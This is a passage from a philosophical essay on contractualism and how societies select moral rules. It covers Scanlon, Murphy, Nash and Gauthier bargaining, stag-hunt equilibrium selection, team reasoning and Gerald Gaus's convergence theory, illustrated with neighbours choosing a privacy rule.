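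D'Agostino and Gaus both think Rawls's project has failed, but they may overstate the damage. Every conception in the family protects basic rights, so Rawls can still say that no just society would persecute a religion. But the conceptions may differ on, for example, how much economic inequality to allow. On such questions, the conception that a society's institutions follow will depend partly on which one its citizens actually support.

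### Imagining that everyone accepts

Scanlon's test contains something similar to strict compliance, because the reasons he counts include the effects of living under a principle that people generally accept. One important effect is security. Scanlon points out that people want both freedom from intrusion and justified confidence that nobody will intrude, and they get that confidence from knowing that others accept principles against intruding.

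So the test does involve acceptance, because the theorist imagines that everybody accepts a principle and asks what objections people would then have. In effect, she applies the acceptance map to a single pattern, universal acceptance. If nobody could reasonably reject the principle under those conditions, universal acceptance is a fixed point. There may be other fixed points, because people's reasons may be different when few others accept.

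Liam Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, argues that philosophers are not entitled to assume this. Legislators can judge a law by the effects it would have if people generally complied, because enforcement will make most people comply. Someone who devises a moral principle cannot enforce it and has no reason to expect any particular level of acceptance. Murphy imagines working out the best zoning code for New York, one stricter than the existing law. He says it would be "mad" to tell his neighbours that their legal home improvements are immoral because the city would be better if everyone followed his code.

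His other main example is a principle that permits taking one of a person's kidneys by force to save someone else's life. The principle looks acceptable if we compare only the burdens on those two people, but terrible if we imagine that everyone accepts it, because we would all live in fear. Murphy asks how that imaginary fear could affect whether it is wrong to take a kidney in our world, where most people do not accept the principle.

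Imagining a lower level of acceptance does not help. Some rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best consequences, assume that 90 per cent of people accept the rules. But rules designed for that level may require pointless or harmful acts when only 60 per cent accept them. And as Murphy points out, we cannot work out what the world would be like from the percentage alone. We also need to know what the remaining people believe, and they could be anything from Kantians to psychopaths.

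Murphy would keep Scanlon's comparison of reasons but apply it to "cases like this in circumstances like these". Suppose I invite you to rely on what I say I will do, and you do. I must then do what I can to prevent you from losing by it, because I exposed you to that loss by doing something I did not have to do. This argument does not depend on what anyone else accepts. It is a purer version of the view that reasons come first, and it is not circular, but it covers less of morality. Murphy limits it to constraints on how we may treat particular people, leaving out the general duty to help those in need, which he thinks falls on people collectively.

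He also exempts Rawls, whose principles are meant for people who design constitutions and make laws. These people can reasonably plan for compliance, since legal sanctions will encourage it. This defence seems fair, but it means that actual institutions have to provide the assurance that Rawls's imagined agreement takes for granted.

The Principle of Established Practices may seem open to the same criticism. A single violation usually does negligible harm, and the practice would be in danger only if many people thought they were free to violate it. Murphy's discussion of litter suggests a better basis for the principle. A child who throws paper out of a car onto clean streets takes unfair advantage of everyone who does not litter, and "What if everyone did that?" is a way of pointing this out. Where everyone already litters, the question has no force. Scanlon agrees that the question presupposes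 an established norm. If the duty is based on fairness to those who comply, we no longer have to imagine anyone's compliance, but the duty then depends even more directly on what other people actually do.

### Where the line falls

Reasons settle agreement on the prohibitions against killing, injuring and deceiving people before anyone accepts them. Promising is harder to classify, but Scanlon treats it the same way, because people have strong reason to want to give and receive assurances, and anyone who finds the duty burdensome can avoid it by not giving assurances. Nieswandt, in *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, counts him among the philosophers who think we can justify the duty to keep promises without the concept of a practice.

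Murphy disagrees. Promises bind even when nobody has relied on them, and he does not think we can explain the value of assurance without referring to the effects of general compliance. In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, Murphy (2025) argues more broadly against natural normative powers, including the supposed power to promise. The dispute matters because Grotius relied on an implicit promise to explain why property conventions and the civil law bind anyone, and Locke followed him on the civil law.

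Property seems to depend largely on convention. Robert Nozick held that property rights exist prior to social cooperation, although Murphy writes as if nobody believed in natural property rights. But even if people have a natural right to what they make, they probably need conventions to settle the details of inheritance, patents and noise. Lovett goes further and suggests that social norms determine much of the structure of our rights to run our own lives. In his example, it is acceptable for Chinese parents to press an unmarried child in their thirties to settle down in a way that would be seriously wrong in England. He admits that this suggestion is controversial.

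Reasons seem to settle most of the gravest prohibitions, while a larger number of everyday rules depend on convention. Scanlon has a good case that there is no real circle for the grave prohibitions. One neighbour may not assault another, however many people in the building do. Even these prohibitions have unclear limits. Scanlon describes many principles as "schemas", which leave us to judge, for example, how serious an emergency must be to justify breaking a promise.

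Scanlon concedes that, for the everyday rules, actual practice determines which one binds people. He does not concede that practice alone gives the rule its authority, or that every rule can acquire authority through practice. His principle gives nobody a duty to comply with an unfair practice, however widely people accept it.

The size of the concession depends on what "unnecessarily burdensome" means. Suppose the doorbell exception would protect the neighbours' privacy just as well as the total ban, with less burden. On a strict reading, the ban is unnecessarily burdensome and would not bind anyone even if the whole building accepted it. Established practice could then settle which rule binds only when the alternatives are equally good. On a looser reading, the trouble of replacing an established rule also counts as a burden, so that rule could be somewhat worse than an alternative and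 still bind. Scanlon says people can define privacy rights in different ways, which suggests the looser reading, but he does not say how much worse an established rule may be. The more leeway he allows, the more the neighbours' duties will depend on which rule their building happened to adopt.

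## The view that rationality picks one equilibrium

Even if reasons favor neither the total ban nor the doorbell exception, ideally rational people might still all choose the same rule. Some theorists have hoped they would, because people who all reason perfectly should reach the same conclusion about what the others will do.

### What rational bargainers would agree to

When people want different rules, choosing between them is a bargaining problem. Suppose Ann and Ben are considering rules for the courtyard. We can write each rule as a pair of numbers, its value to Ann followed by its value to Ben. Having no rule is worth (0, 0). The best rules available lie along two straight lines, one from (0, 10) to (5, 10) and the other from (5, 10) to (10, 0). Ann can gain along the first line without Ben losing anything, but on the second, Ben loses two points for each point she gains.

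The numbers represent each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. A rule worth 5 to Ann is as good for her as an even chance of 10 or 0. Each person's scale is arbitrary. Ben's numbers would represent the same preferences if they were all doubled, so we can't infer from (5, 10) that Ben gains more than Ann.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences fully. He required their agreement to meet four conditions:

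- No other available agreement is better for both of them.
- The agreement does not depend on the scale we use for either person's preferences.
- If some options that they did not choose become unavailable, they still make the same agreement.
- If their situation is symmetrical, so that they could swap places without changing it, they gain equally.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximise the product of the two people's gains. On the second line in our example, Ann gets *x* and Ben gets 20 − 2*x*. The product *x*(20 − 2*x*) is greatest when *x* is 5, so Nash's solution is (5, 10).

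The proof for this case starts by supposing that Ann and Ben had more options, with the second line continuing upwards to (0, 20). If we halve Ben's numbers, the line runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10) and the situation is symmetrical, so they must agree on (5, 5). In the original units, this is (5, 10). If we then remove the extra options, all of which gave Ben more than 10, (5, 10) is still available, so they still choose it.

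Ben's highest possible gain has fallen from 20 to 10, but the agreement is the same. David Gauthier thought the agreement should depend on what each person could have hoped for. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), his bargainers begin by claiming as much as they can get without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement. Ann and Ben both claim 10. They can't both get 10, so each has to concede something. *Social Contract II* (Binmore 1988) sets out a person's relative concession as the part of the claim they give up divided by everything they stood to gain. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

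| Agreement | Product of gains | Ann's concession | Ben's concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) | 50 | one half | none |
| (6.7, 6.7) | about 44 | one third | one third |

For two people, Gauthier's principle gives the same result as a solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky had already derived from different axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). Their four axioms, like Nash's, lead to a unique solution, but they replaced his condition about unavailable options with a requirement that a person's gain reflect improvements in what is available to her. If Ann and Ben could at first choose only from the line between (0, 10) and (10, 0), both rules would give (5, 5). Adding the better options around (5, 10) leaves more for each of them at any level the other might demand. Nash's rule gives the whole improvement to Ben, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's divides it between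 them.

So two plausible sets of conditions lead the same rational people to different agreements. A defender could try to show that rationality requires one set and not the other. But critics have mainly attacked symmetry, which both sets include. Nash first explained symmetry as equal bargaining skill, but later withdrew this explanation because perfectly rational people would not differ in skill. A better defence is that the same choices are rational for two people in the same position, so neither can expect to do better than the other.

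Robert Sugden objected in 1990 that such arguments assume that rationality picks out a single answer. Suppose two people are dividing ten points, and both expect the first to get six and the second four. If the second demands five, they will reach no agreement, so he does best to demand four. The first likewise does best to demand six, and neither is making a mistake. If we already knew that reason singles out one division, we could infer from symmetry that it is five each, but the theory was supposed to show that reason does single one out.

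John Thrasher concludes that symmetry is a substantive constraint and not part of rationality. A theorist who relies on it to get a unique contract has therefore not derived justice from rationality alone. Peter Vanderschraaf adds that the bargainers would need to know an unrealistic amount about one another, and he prefers to treat divisions as conventions that people learn. Thomas Schelling raised a more basic doubt in the 1950s. His *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* argued that the pure "moveless" bargaining game may not exist, or may differ from what theorists had supposed.

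Gauthier answered that equal rationality does constrain the bargainers. Each wants to concede as little as possible, so nobody can expect another rational person to make a concession she would not make herself. Binmore finds this attractive when two people are in equivalent circumstances. But Gauthier has to treat their circumstances as equivalent whenever they face the same relative concessions, and he doesn't explain why relative concessions are the right measure. Ben could point out that moving from Gauthier's solution to Nash's would reduce Ann's gain by a quarter and increase his own by half. It is hard to see why pressing this point would make him less rational than Ann.

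Gauthier endorsed Nash's solution in 1993, but he later returned to a principle much like his original one, which makes the smallest share of potential gain as large as possible. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected essays, Hurley explains that Gauthier also set a looser test, which requires any acceptable alternative to be relatively efficient and relatively fair. Both agreements in our example could pass this test.

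### Whether the procedure can settle it

Binmore thinks that a bargaining problem has no definite answer until we specify how people negotiate. In a game Nash proposed, Ann and Ben announce demands at the same time. Each gets what they demanded if the demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. If they know exactly which demands are compatible, there are many equilibria on the line from (5, 10) to (10, 0). At (8, 4), for example, either person would lose everything by demanding more and gain nothing by demanding less.

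Now suppose they are slightly unsure where the limit lies. Someone who raises her demand by 1 per cent gains 1 per cent if the demands are still compatible, but makes it a little more likely that they aren't. At (8, 4), 1 per cent of Ann's demand is 0.08, which takes up as much room as 0.16 for Ben, while 1 per cent of Ben's demand is only 0.04. Ann's increase is therefore four times as risky as Ben's for the same percentage gain, so they can't both be content with their demands. At (5, 10), the two increases are equally risky. Slight uncertainty thus leads them close to Nash's solution.

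Other procedures lead to other solutions. Binmore describes a game devised by Hervé Moulin that leads to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. The players first bid probabilities in an auction. The winner proposes an agreement, and if the other player accepts, a referee holds a lottery that puts the agreement into effect with the probability that won the auction. Binmore considers these rules unnatural and asks who organised the game and what makes the players obey.

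He may be right that Nash's game is closer to real negotiation. But a theorist of hypothetical agreement can't observe how the imagined parties negotiate, so has to choose a procedure for them. If different procedures lead to different agreements, this choice needs its own justification, and rationality doesn't seem to provide one.

A recent attempt to do without such choices has a similar problem. The philosopher Michael Moehler argues that purely prudent people who share no moral ideals and would otherwise fight would all adopt one principle for resolving their conflicts. It guarantees everyone a minimum standard of living if there is enough for that, and divides the rest according to bargaining power. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, reconstruct his argument as a game in which two people each choose Moehler's principle, a principle that gives everything to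 the first person, or one that gives everything to the second. They fight if their choices differ. Messina and Wiens conclude that a successful argument for Moehler's principle needs assumptions beyond the standard account of rationality.

It matters a great deal that the list is short. Suppose ten units are at stake and a fight would leave each side with four. Nobody would accept a principle that gives them nothing, so the two extreme principles are ruled out. But if the list also included equal division and a division of 5.5 to 4.5, both would be equilibria, because either would give each side more than the four it would get by fighting.

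### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

People can face several equilibria even when, unlike bargainers, they agree about which is best. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 4 if both accept a rule. Anyone who refuses gets 3 whatever the other does, and anyone who accepts alone gets 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though any of them can catch a hare alone.

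| | Ben accepts | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann accepts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann refuses** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

There are two equilibria, one in which both accept and one in which both refuse. Joint acceptance is payoff dominant, meaning that it is better for everyone than the other equilibrium. But if *p* is the probability that Ben accepts, Ann gets 4*p* on average from accepting and 3 from refusing. She should accept only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that he will.

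If she thinks he is equally likely to accept or refuse, accepting brings 2 on average and refusing still brings 3. In a symmetrical game with two people and two options, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its action is the better choice for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to choose either option. Joint refusal is therefore risk dominant here. Hédoin's game has a threshold of exactly one half, so neither of its equilibria is risk dominant.

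In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general procedure for finding a single solution to every game. They gave payoff dominance priority, so in this stag hunt both people accept. When payoff dominance does not decide the matter, their procedure compares equilibria by risk dominance. If we set payoff dominance aside, we can see how this works with Ann and Ben:

1. Ben doesn't know how likely Ann thinks he is to accept, so he treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
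2. Ann would accept only if her probability was at least 0.75, so Ben gives her a 25 per cent chance of accepting.
3. Accepting would then bring him 1 on average, compared with 3 for refusing, so he plans to refuse.
4. Ann reasons about Ben in the same way and also plans to refuse.

These plans already form an equilibrium. If they did not, a "tracing procedure" would gradually replace each person's initial guess about the other with what the other was actually planning, until their plans formed an equilibrium.

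It is not obvious why payoff dominance should come first. Joint acceptance would be better for both, but that doesn't help a rational person who doubts that the other will accept. Talking may not remove the doubt either, as Robert Aumann pointed out for games with a slightly different structure. In Hédoin's game, someone who intends to act wrongly gets 2 if the other person acts rightly and 1 otherwise. He would therefore promise to act rightly whatever he intended, so the other person learns nothing from his promise. In 1995 Harsanyi published a new theory that dropped payoff dominance and relied on risk dominance. His two theories therefore select different equilibria in Ann and Ben's stag hunt. People in experiments do not consistently follow either criterion.

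Harsanyi and Selten also required the solution to treat people in matching positions alike. Suppose Ann gets 2 and Ben gets 1 if both support the total ban, Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 2 if both support the doorbell exception, and neither gets anything if they differ. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each supports their own favourite with probability two thirds. Their theory therefore selects this equilibrium, even though Ann and Ben fail to agree five times in nine and each gets two thirds on average, less than the 1 that either would get by giving way.

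### How a little doubt can leave one equilibrium

In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a way to select an equilibrium without adding a new principle of rationality, by making the players slightly unsure of the payoffs. Such games are called global games because the players have to consider a range of possible payoffs.

Suppose refusing pays an unknown amount *r*, and the other payoffs in the stag hunt stay the same. Ann and Ben each have a private estimate that is within 0.1 of the true value. Beforehand, they regarded all values over a wide range as equally likely, including some below 0 and some above 4. The argument then goes step by step:

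1. A person whose estimate is above 4 refuses, because even joint acceptance would pay only 4.
2. Someone whose estimate is just below 4 knows that the other person's estimate is as likely to be above hers as below it. If it is above 4, the other person refuses. She therefore gives the other at most about an even chance of accepting. Accepting would bring her at most about 2, so she refuses as well.
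3. The other person can work this out, so someone with a slightly lower estimate also has at most about an even chance of being joined. The same reasoning continues downwards until the estimate reaches 2, where an even chance of being joined makes accepting as good as refusing.
4. A person whose estimate is below 0 accepts. Someone just above 0 then has at least about an even chance of being joined, so she accepts too, and this reasoning continues upwards to 2.

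The only strategy left is to accept if one's estimate is below 2 and refuse if it is above 2. If *r* is really 3, Ann and Ben both refuse, so this reasoning leads them to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

This happens even though both are certain that *r* is well below 4. If Ann's estimate is 3, she knows that Ben's is no higher than 3.2. But if his were 3.2, he could not rule out that hers was 3.4, and if hers were 3.4, she could not rule out that his was 3.6. After six such steps, the chain passes 4. So both know that *r* is below 4, but this is not common knowledge. If it were common knowledge that *r* is exactly 3, the chain could not begin, and there would again be two equilibria. Any private doubt about *r*, however small, is enough to rule out the second one.

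Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed these games further and studied what happens when people also share public information. In a standard version, a rule takes hold only if a large enough share of a population accepts it, and nobody knows exactly how large that share must be. Each person has a private estimate of it, and everyone hears a public report. There is always a single equilibrium if the typical error in the private estimates is at most about 2.5 times the square of the typical error in the report. With a private error of 0.1 and a public error of 0.5, the limit is about 0.63, so the condition holds. If the public error falls to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.025 and several equilibria become possible. More accurate private estimates, however, make the condition easier to meet.

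This is a serious difficulty for the idea that better-informed people would be more likely to agree on one rule, because idealisation can make the selection problem worse. One way to avoid the circularity in "full information" was to make it common knowledge how each neighbour would respond to every pattern of acceptance. In a stag hunt, that would remove the doubt that had ruled out all but one equilibrium, so the others would return. In Binmore's treatment of Nash's demand game, the many equilibria also return once the bargainers know exactly which demands are compatible.

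A theorist could leave the idealised neighbours with a little private doubt, but would have to specify which doubts they have. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that, for a wide class of games, suitable small doubts can lead rational players to any choice they might make under common knowledge. So some doubts would lead Ann and Ben to accept and others to refuse. Carlsson and van Damme's kind of doubt is natural to assume, but in this case it leads rational people to the equilibrium they both like less. Few contract theorists would want to treat that outcome as settling whether a rule is justified.

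### Asking what "we" should do

In a game called Hi-Lo, two people each choose High or Low. If both choose High, each gets 2, if both choose Low, each gets 1, and otherwise they get nothing. High is both payoff dominant and risk dominant, and it seems obvious that rational people would choose it.

But standard game theory does not quite explain why, because Ann and Ben face the same circular problem as the five neighbours. Each should choose whichever of High or Low the other will choose.

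Donald Regan used a similar case in 1980 to criticise act utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences. Two people each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth 0. When neither pushes, each is doing the best they can given the other's choice, because pushing alone would reduce the total from 6 to 0. Both have then done what act utilitarianism requires, even though pushing together would have produced the best result. Regan proposed that people should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best result possible, given what those who aren't cooperating do.

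Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a more general account, which they call team reasoning. Ann asks "What should we do?", compares the combinations of actions available to her and Ben, and does her part in the best one. In Regan's case, the four combinations are worth 10, 6, 0 and 0, and the best is for both to push, so Ann pushes. If Ben reasons the same way, he pushes too. This avoids the circularity because neither tries to work out what the other will do before choosing.

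Team reasoning explains why payoff dominance seems so compelling. "Choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone" needs little defence as an answer to what two people should do together, but it lacks support as advice to one person who takes the other's behaviour as given. Team reasoning also suits many hypothetical agreements, because impartial people looking for common rules might well ask what they should all do. If all five neighbours would be best off with everyone accepting the filming rule, team reasoning selects universal acceptance, even if universal refusal is also a fixed point.

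However, this works only if the group has a best option. If Ann prefers the total ban and Ben prefers the doorbell exception, "What should we do?" has no answer until they have a way to weigh her preferences against his. Adding up their gains would require comparing one person's gains with another's, which Nash's axioms do not allow. In the courtyard example, the sum is greatest at (5, 10), but if we multiply all of Ann's numbers by three, which describes the same preferences, the sum is greatest at the rule that gives Ben nothing. Bacharach takes a team's common objective as given. Sugden later looks instead for plans that benefit each member, but when several plans do, the bargaining problem returns.

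Gauthier's later view has the same limit. According to Hurley, Gauthier came to reject the idea that each person should maximise in response to the others. He thought rational people should instead aim for an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. In Regan's case, this recommends that both push. In the courtyard example, though, every agreement from (5, 10) to (10, 0) is such an outcome.

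A group can also have several equally good options. Bacharach imagined two people who each have to mark one of ten shapes, nine triangles and one circle, and who win only if they mark the same one. If they pick any shape at random, they match one time in ten. If each picks a triangle at random, they match one time in nine, but if both mark the circle, they always match. Once they describe their options as picking any shape, picking a triangle or picking the circle, the problem is like Hi-Lo, and team reasoning leads them both to mark the circle. This depends on both sorting the shapes the same way. The five neighbours may share no such description, or one may see the total ban as the simple option while another sees the doorbell exception as the normal one.

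Even when there is a single best option, people may be unsure who else is asking "What should we do?" Suppose that in Regan's case each person has an independent 50 per cent chance of reasoning as a member of the group, and otherwise leaves their button alone. If those who reason this way push, both push a quarter of the time, neither pushes a quarter of the time, and one pushes alone half the time. The average result is 4, which is worse than the 6 they would get if nobody ever pushed. Pushing is the better plan only if each person has more than a 75 per cent chance of reasoning as a member of the group. In Bacharach's theory, the team takes into account that some members may not play their part.

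A theorist could stipulate that idealised people all reason as a group and that this is common knowledge, in which case they would find the best common option whenever there is one. But this assumes more than that they are informed, impartial and individually rational. Bacharach holds that whether people think of themselves as "we" is a matter of psychology and that reason does not require it. Sugden thinks that a person should reason as a member of a group only if she has grounds for confidence that the others will too. Ann may then be willing to ask what "we" should do only if she expects Ben to, and Ben only if he expects Ann to. That again leaves two equilibria, one in which both reason as a group and one in which neither does.

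## The view that actual convergence picks one

In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gerald Gaus argues that idealised deliberation narrows the possible rules to those that everyone has reason to accept, but he does not expect it to select a single rule. Actual people then settle on one of these rules by adjusting to one another, and it becomes the justified rule.

### From an eligible set to one rule

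Gaus calls the deliberators in the first stage Members of the Public, who are moderately idealised versions of actual people. In his *Précis* of the book (2013), they compare proposed rules two at a time, each by her own values. Each also decides whether a proposal is so bad that she would rather have no rule on the matter. The eligible set contains the rules that every member prefers to no rule.

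Suppose the five neighbours have four proposals: the total ban, the doorbell exception, a rule allowing any camera that has a notice beside it, and a rule requiring everyone to film their own landing. One neighbour would rather have no rule than film her landing, so the last proposal is not eligible. Gaus also discards any proposal if everyone prefers another (a type of Pareto rule). All five prefer the doorbell exception to the notice rule, so the notice rule is also eliminated. That leaves the ban, which three neighbours prefer, and the exception, which two prefer. Gaus holds that neither is better than the other from an impartial point of view.

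Deliberation can settle more about basic rights. Gaus thinks people will all endorse rights to freedom and to protection from harm, manipulation and invasion if they set aside their differences and consider only what they need as agents with their own aims. But these rights are vague. The neighbours may all accept a right to privacy and still have to choose between the ban and the exception as interpretations of it. Choices of this kind are left to the second stage.

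In *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996), Gaus let societies choose from the set by a procedure such as a democratic vote. Vallier (2022), in *The Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus*, explains that Gaus later changed his mind because people disagree about procedures as well as rules. If everyone must have reason to accept the procedure, and several procedures pass that test, people need a further procedure to choose among them, and so on without end.

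Convergence avoids this regress because nobody chooses a procedure. Each person decides what to do in light of what the others are doing. Ben would have liked the doorbell exception, but if most of the building follows the ban, he has a reason of his own to follow it too, whether or not he thinks the others arrived at it fairly or sensibly.

The process depends on increasing returns, meaning each person gains more from following a rule as more people follow it. A small early lead can grow until everyone follows the same rule. That lead may come from something trivial, such as who moved in first or whose camera broke. Gaus accepts this, and Vallier calls the resulting justifications path-dependent because they rest partly on accidents of history.

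Gaus also claims that an actual equilibrium has moral properties that merely possible ones lack. Suppose Ann tells Ben to take down his doorbell camera before the residents of their building have settled on a rule. Ben can answer that he has as much reason to follow the exception as she has to follow the ban, so her demand rests only on her opinion of which rule is better. Once the other residents follow the ban, Ben can only join them or act alone, and by his own values he prefers the ban. Ann can now demand that he comply, and he has reason to do so without deferring to her judgement, even if he still believes the exception would have been better. Gaus thinks this solves Rousseau's problem of how people can live under common rules and remain free.

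Convergence alone does not give a rule authority. If the building had settled on compulsory filming, that rule would have no authority over the neighbour who would rather have no rule. So the first stage remains hypothetical, and convergence at the second stage cannot correct errors made in the first.

### Two games about justice

People who disagree about justice do not always adjust to one another. *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (Gaus 2018) contrasts two ways of reasoning about what to do. Some people think they ought to do whatever they conclude everyone ought to do, even if nobody else does it. Bicchieri has compared morality in this sense to brushing one's teeth, since a person can achieve the purpose without anyone else's help. Others think justice is largely a relation between people, which nobody can bring about alone.

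Gaus turns each way of reasoning into a game. Suppose Ann thinks justice requires the total ban and Ben thinks it requires the doorbell exception. The table gives Ann's ranking of each outcome, followed by Ben's.

| Outcome | Go Your Own Way | Reconciliation Game |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow Ann's rule | 1st, 4th | 1st, 2nd |
| Both follow Ben's rule | 4th, 1st | 2nd, 1st |
| Each follows their own rule | 2nd, 2nd | 3rd, 3rd |
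| Each follows the other's rule | 3rd, 3rd | 4th, 4th |

In Go Your Own Way, Ann's worst outcome is for both to follow Ben's rule, because then nobody does what she thinks just. Whatever Ben does, she does better by following her own rule. If he follows her rule too, she gets her first choice instead of her third, and if he doesn't, she gets her second instead of her fourth. The same is true of Ben. So the only equilibrium is for each to follow their own rule, and no other outcome is better for both, so they have nothing to bargain over.

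Each will then see the other as a wrongdoer. Gaus cites evidence that people tend to retaliate when others punish them for something they don't consider wrong, which can start a cycle of punishment and counter-punishment.

In the Reconciliation Game, Ann still prefers the ban and Ben the exception, but each would rather share the other's rule than share none. Each therefore does better to follow whichever rule the other follows, so there are two equilibria, one for each rule. Whichever they reach, one of them will think they share the second-best rule.

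According to Gaus, which game a person is in depends on how important just relations with others are compared with acting on her own judgement, and on how much less just the other person's rule is than hers.

Suppose Ann values acting on the ban at 10 and acting on the exception at 6, and sharing either rule with Ben adds *s*. Joining him on the exception is then worth 6 + *s* to her, and keeping to the ban alone is worth 10. She will join him if *s* is more than 4, the difference in value to her between the two rules. A person can therefore refuse to reconcile because she cares little about sharing rules or because she finds the other rule very unjust.

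The two people's rankings may also come from different games. If Ann ranks the outcomes as in Go Your Own Way and Ben ranks them as in the Reconciliation Game, Ann follows the ban whatever Ben does, and Ben's best response is to join her, so the only equilibrium is for both to follow the ban. A person who won't change her choice can therefore remove the selection problem, but the result is the rule she prefers.

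### How larger groups organise themselves

Gaus's 2011 book deals mainly with people who already have reason to share rules. According to the PPE Society's *Jerry Gaus*, by the end of his career he worried that this left out too much diversity, because people also disagree about how much they value living under shared rules, and with whom. *Self-organizing moral systems* (Gaus 2018) therefore presents several simple agent-based models, in which each simulated individual acts on its own view of justice, including how much reconciliation matters, and responds to what the others have decided. No individual or planner chooses a rule for the whole group.

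Gaus found that agents with diverse, and sometimes even polarised, views could come to share rules under a surprisingly wide range of conditions. Greater diversity sometimes made agreement more likely. He attributes the basic pattern of convergence to increasing returns. A rule becomes more attractive as it gains followers, and eventually even people who strongly prefer another rule and care little about reconciliation may adopt it.

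An invented example makes the result about diversity less surprising. A larger building has ten residents, of whom six start out following the ban and four start out following the doorbell exception. Each resident thinks their own rule is more just by some amount, and also values having each additional person follow the same rule as they do. A resident who prefers the exception switches to the ban when having more people follow the same rule as her is worth more to her than the justice she thinks she is giving up.

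Suppose first that all ten residents think their own rule is better by 4 points and value each companion at 1 point. Someone who prefers the exception will switch only if at least seven of the nine others follow the ban, since 7 − 2 = 5 is more than 4, but 6 − 3 = 3 is not. Only six follow it, so nobody moves and the building stays divided. Now suppose the four who prefer the exception differ from one another:

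| Resident | How much better she thinks the exception is | Value of each companion | Others who must follow the ban before she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Dev | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Esther | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Farid | 4 | ½ | 9 |

Clara joins the original six, which makes seven. That is enough for Dev to join, which brings in Esther and finally Farid, who is the least easily swayed by others. All ten now follow the ban, even though the four residents' average threshold has risen from 7 to 7.5.

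As with Granovetter's rioters, a small change can break the chain. If Dev needed eight others instead of seven, the chain would stop after Clara. Diversity therefore helps only when it leaves no such gaps. If all four thought the exception better by 10 points and valued each companion at 1 point, none would switch even if everyone else did. Gaus agrees that deep polarisation blocks reconciliation.

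A population can also contain too many people who are eager to agree. Vallier reports a result from Gaus's last book, *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), that groups may reconcile better when some members reason mainly from their own point of view than when everybody cares about reconciling. One possible reason is that if Ann and Ben are both accommodating, they may keep swapping rules, each adopting the other's at the same moment, whereas if Ann keeps her rule, Ben can adopt it too.

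Gaus does not treat a group's failure to converge as a failure of morality. People might share some fundamental rules with everyone and follow others only within smaller networks. Such networks are easier to arrange for some matters than for others. Two groups of residents can follow different rules about lending tools, but someone who objects to cameras gains little from belonging to an anti-camera network if her neighbours film the stairs.

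### Why Gaus moved beyond the social contract

Gaus first hoped to supplement the social contract with an account of convergence, but he came to think convergence should replace it. He argues that every contract theorist fixes four things in advance: who belongs to the group, what they disagree about, how strongly they want to reconcile, and what happens if they fail to agree. Rawls, for instance, includes only people ready to propose fair terms and keep to them if others will. His parties therefore all prefer coordinating on fair rules to acting on their own, so they are all in some version of the Reconciliation Game.

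But people's views about justice also affect how far they think they should compromise over it. If they can reasonably disagree about whether filming is unjust, they can also reasonably disagree about whether it is bad enough to fall out over. A theorist who gives every party the same interest in reconciliation has settled the second disagreement for them. In a self-organising model, each person starts with her own answer, and the theorist finds out which combinations lead to shared rules.

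Gaus also doubts that parties to a contract could judge the proposals. He describes a moral perspective as having six parts, including a person's values, the categories she uses and her predictions about the results of different choices. If there were ten reasonable positions on each part, and every combination were reasonable, there would be a million reasonable perspectives, and 100,000 even if everyone agreed completely on values.

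With so many perspectives, a person can't tell what living under a rule would be like, even if she knows that everyone will obey it. Gaus imagines three societies that all comply perfectly with a rule against religious arguments in debates about basic justice. In one, religious citizens withdraw from politics. In another, they keep taking part, perhaps with misgivings. In the third, secular citizens think the rule confirms that religious arguments are worthless, and they become more contemptuous of religion. Someone deciding whether to accept the rule would want to know which of these societies hers would become, and that depends on how the others react to the rule and then to one another.

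This argument is also a problem for Gaus's eligible set. If Members of the Public can't predict what a rule will lead to, they may not know whether they prefer it to no rule. Vallier notes that the later Gaus accepted that we often can't determine whether a rule is publicly justified. Gaus responded that justified institutions help people manage complexity even when nobody fully understands the effects. A more modest defence is that actual convergence gives people experience of living under a rule. After a year under the ban, the neighbours will know much better whether they prefer it to having no rule. But then the first stage, working out which rules are eligible, can't be finished until people have converged on a rule in the second.

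### Whether each person's own standards should decide

Scanlon objects to the way Gaus draws up the eligible set. In Gaus's method, each person assesses a rule by her own standards, so other people's reasons count for her only if she happens to care about them or if they affect what those people will do. Suppose the neighbours consider a rule requiring them all to help anyone in the building who falls seriously ill. Four accept it, but the fifth believes that people who have neglected their health do not deserve help. He prefers having no rule to having this one, so it is not eligible, however badly someone needs help. Scanlon asks about respect for people "whose need for aid is dismissed simply because some people think them unworthy".

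Gaus thinks respect requires justifying a rule to each person on that person's own terms. If the fifth neighbour has reflected properly and still finds no reason to accept the rule, the others can make him help only by putting their judgement in place of his. Vallier connects this with Gaus's view that we can properly blame someone only if he knew, or should have known, that he was doing wrong.

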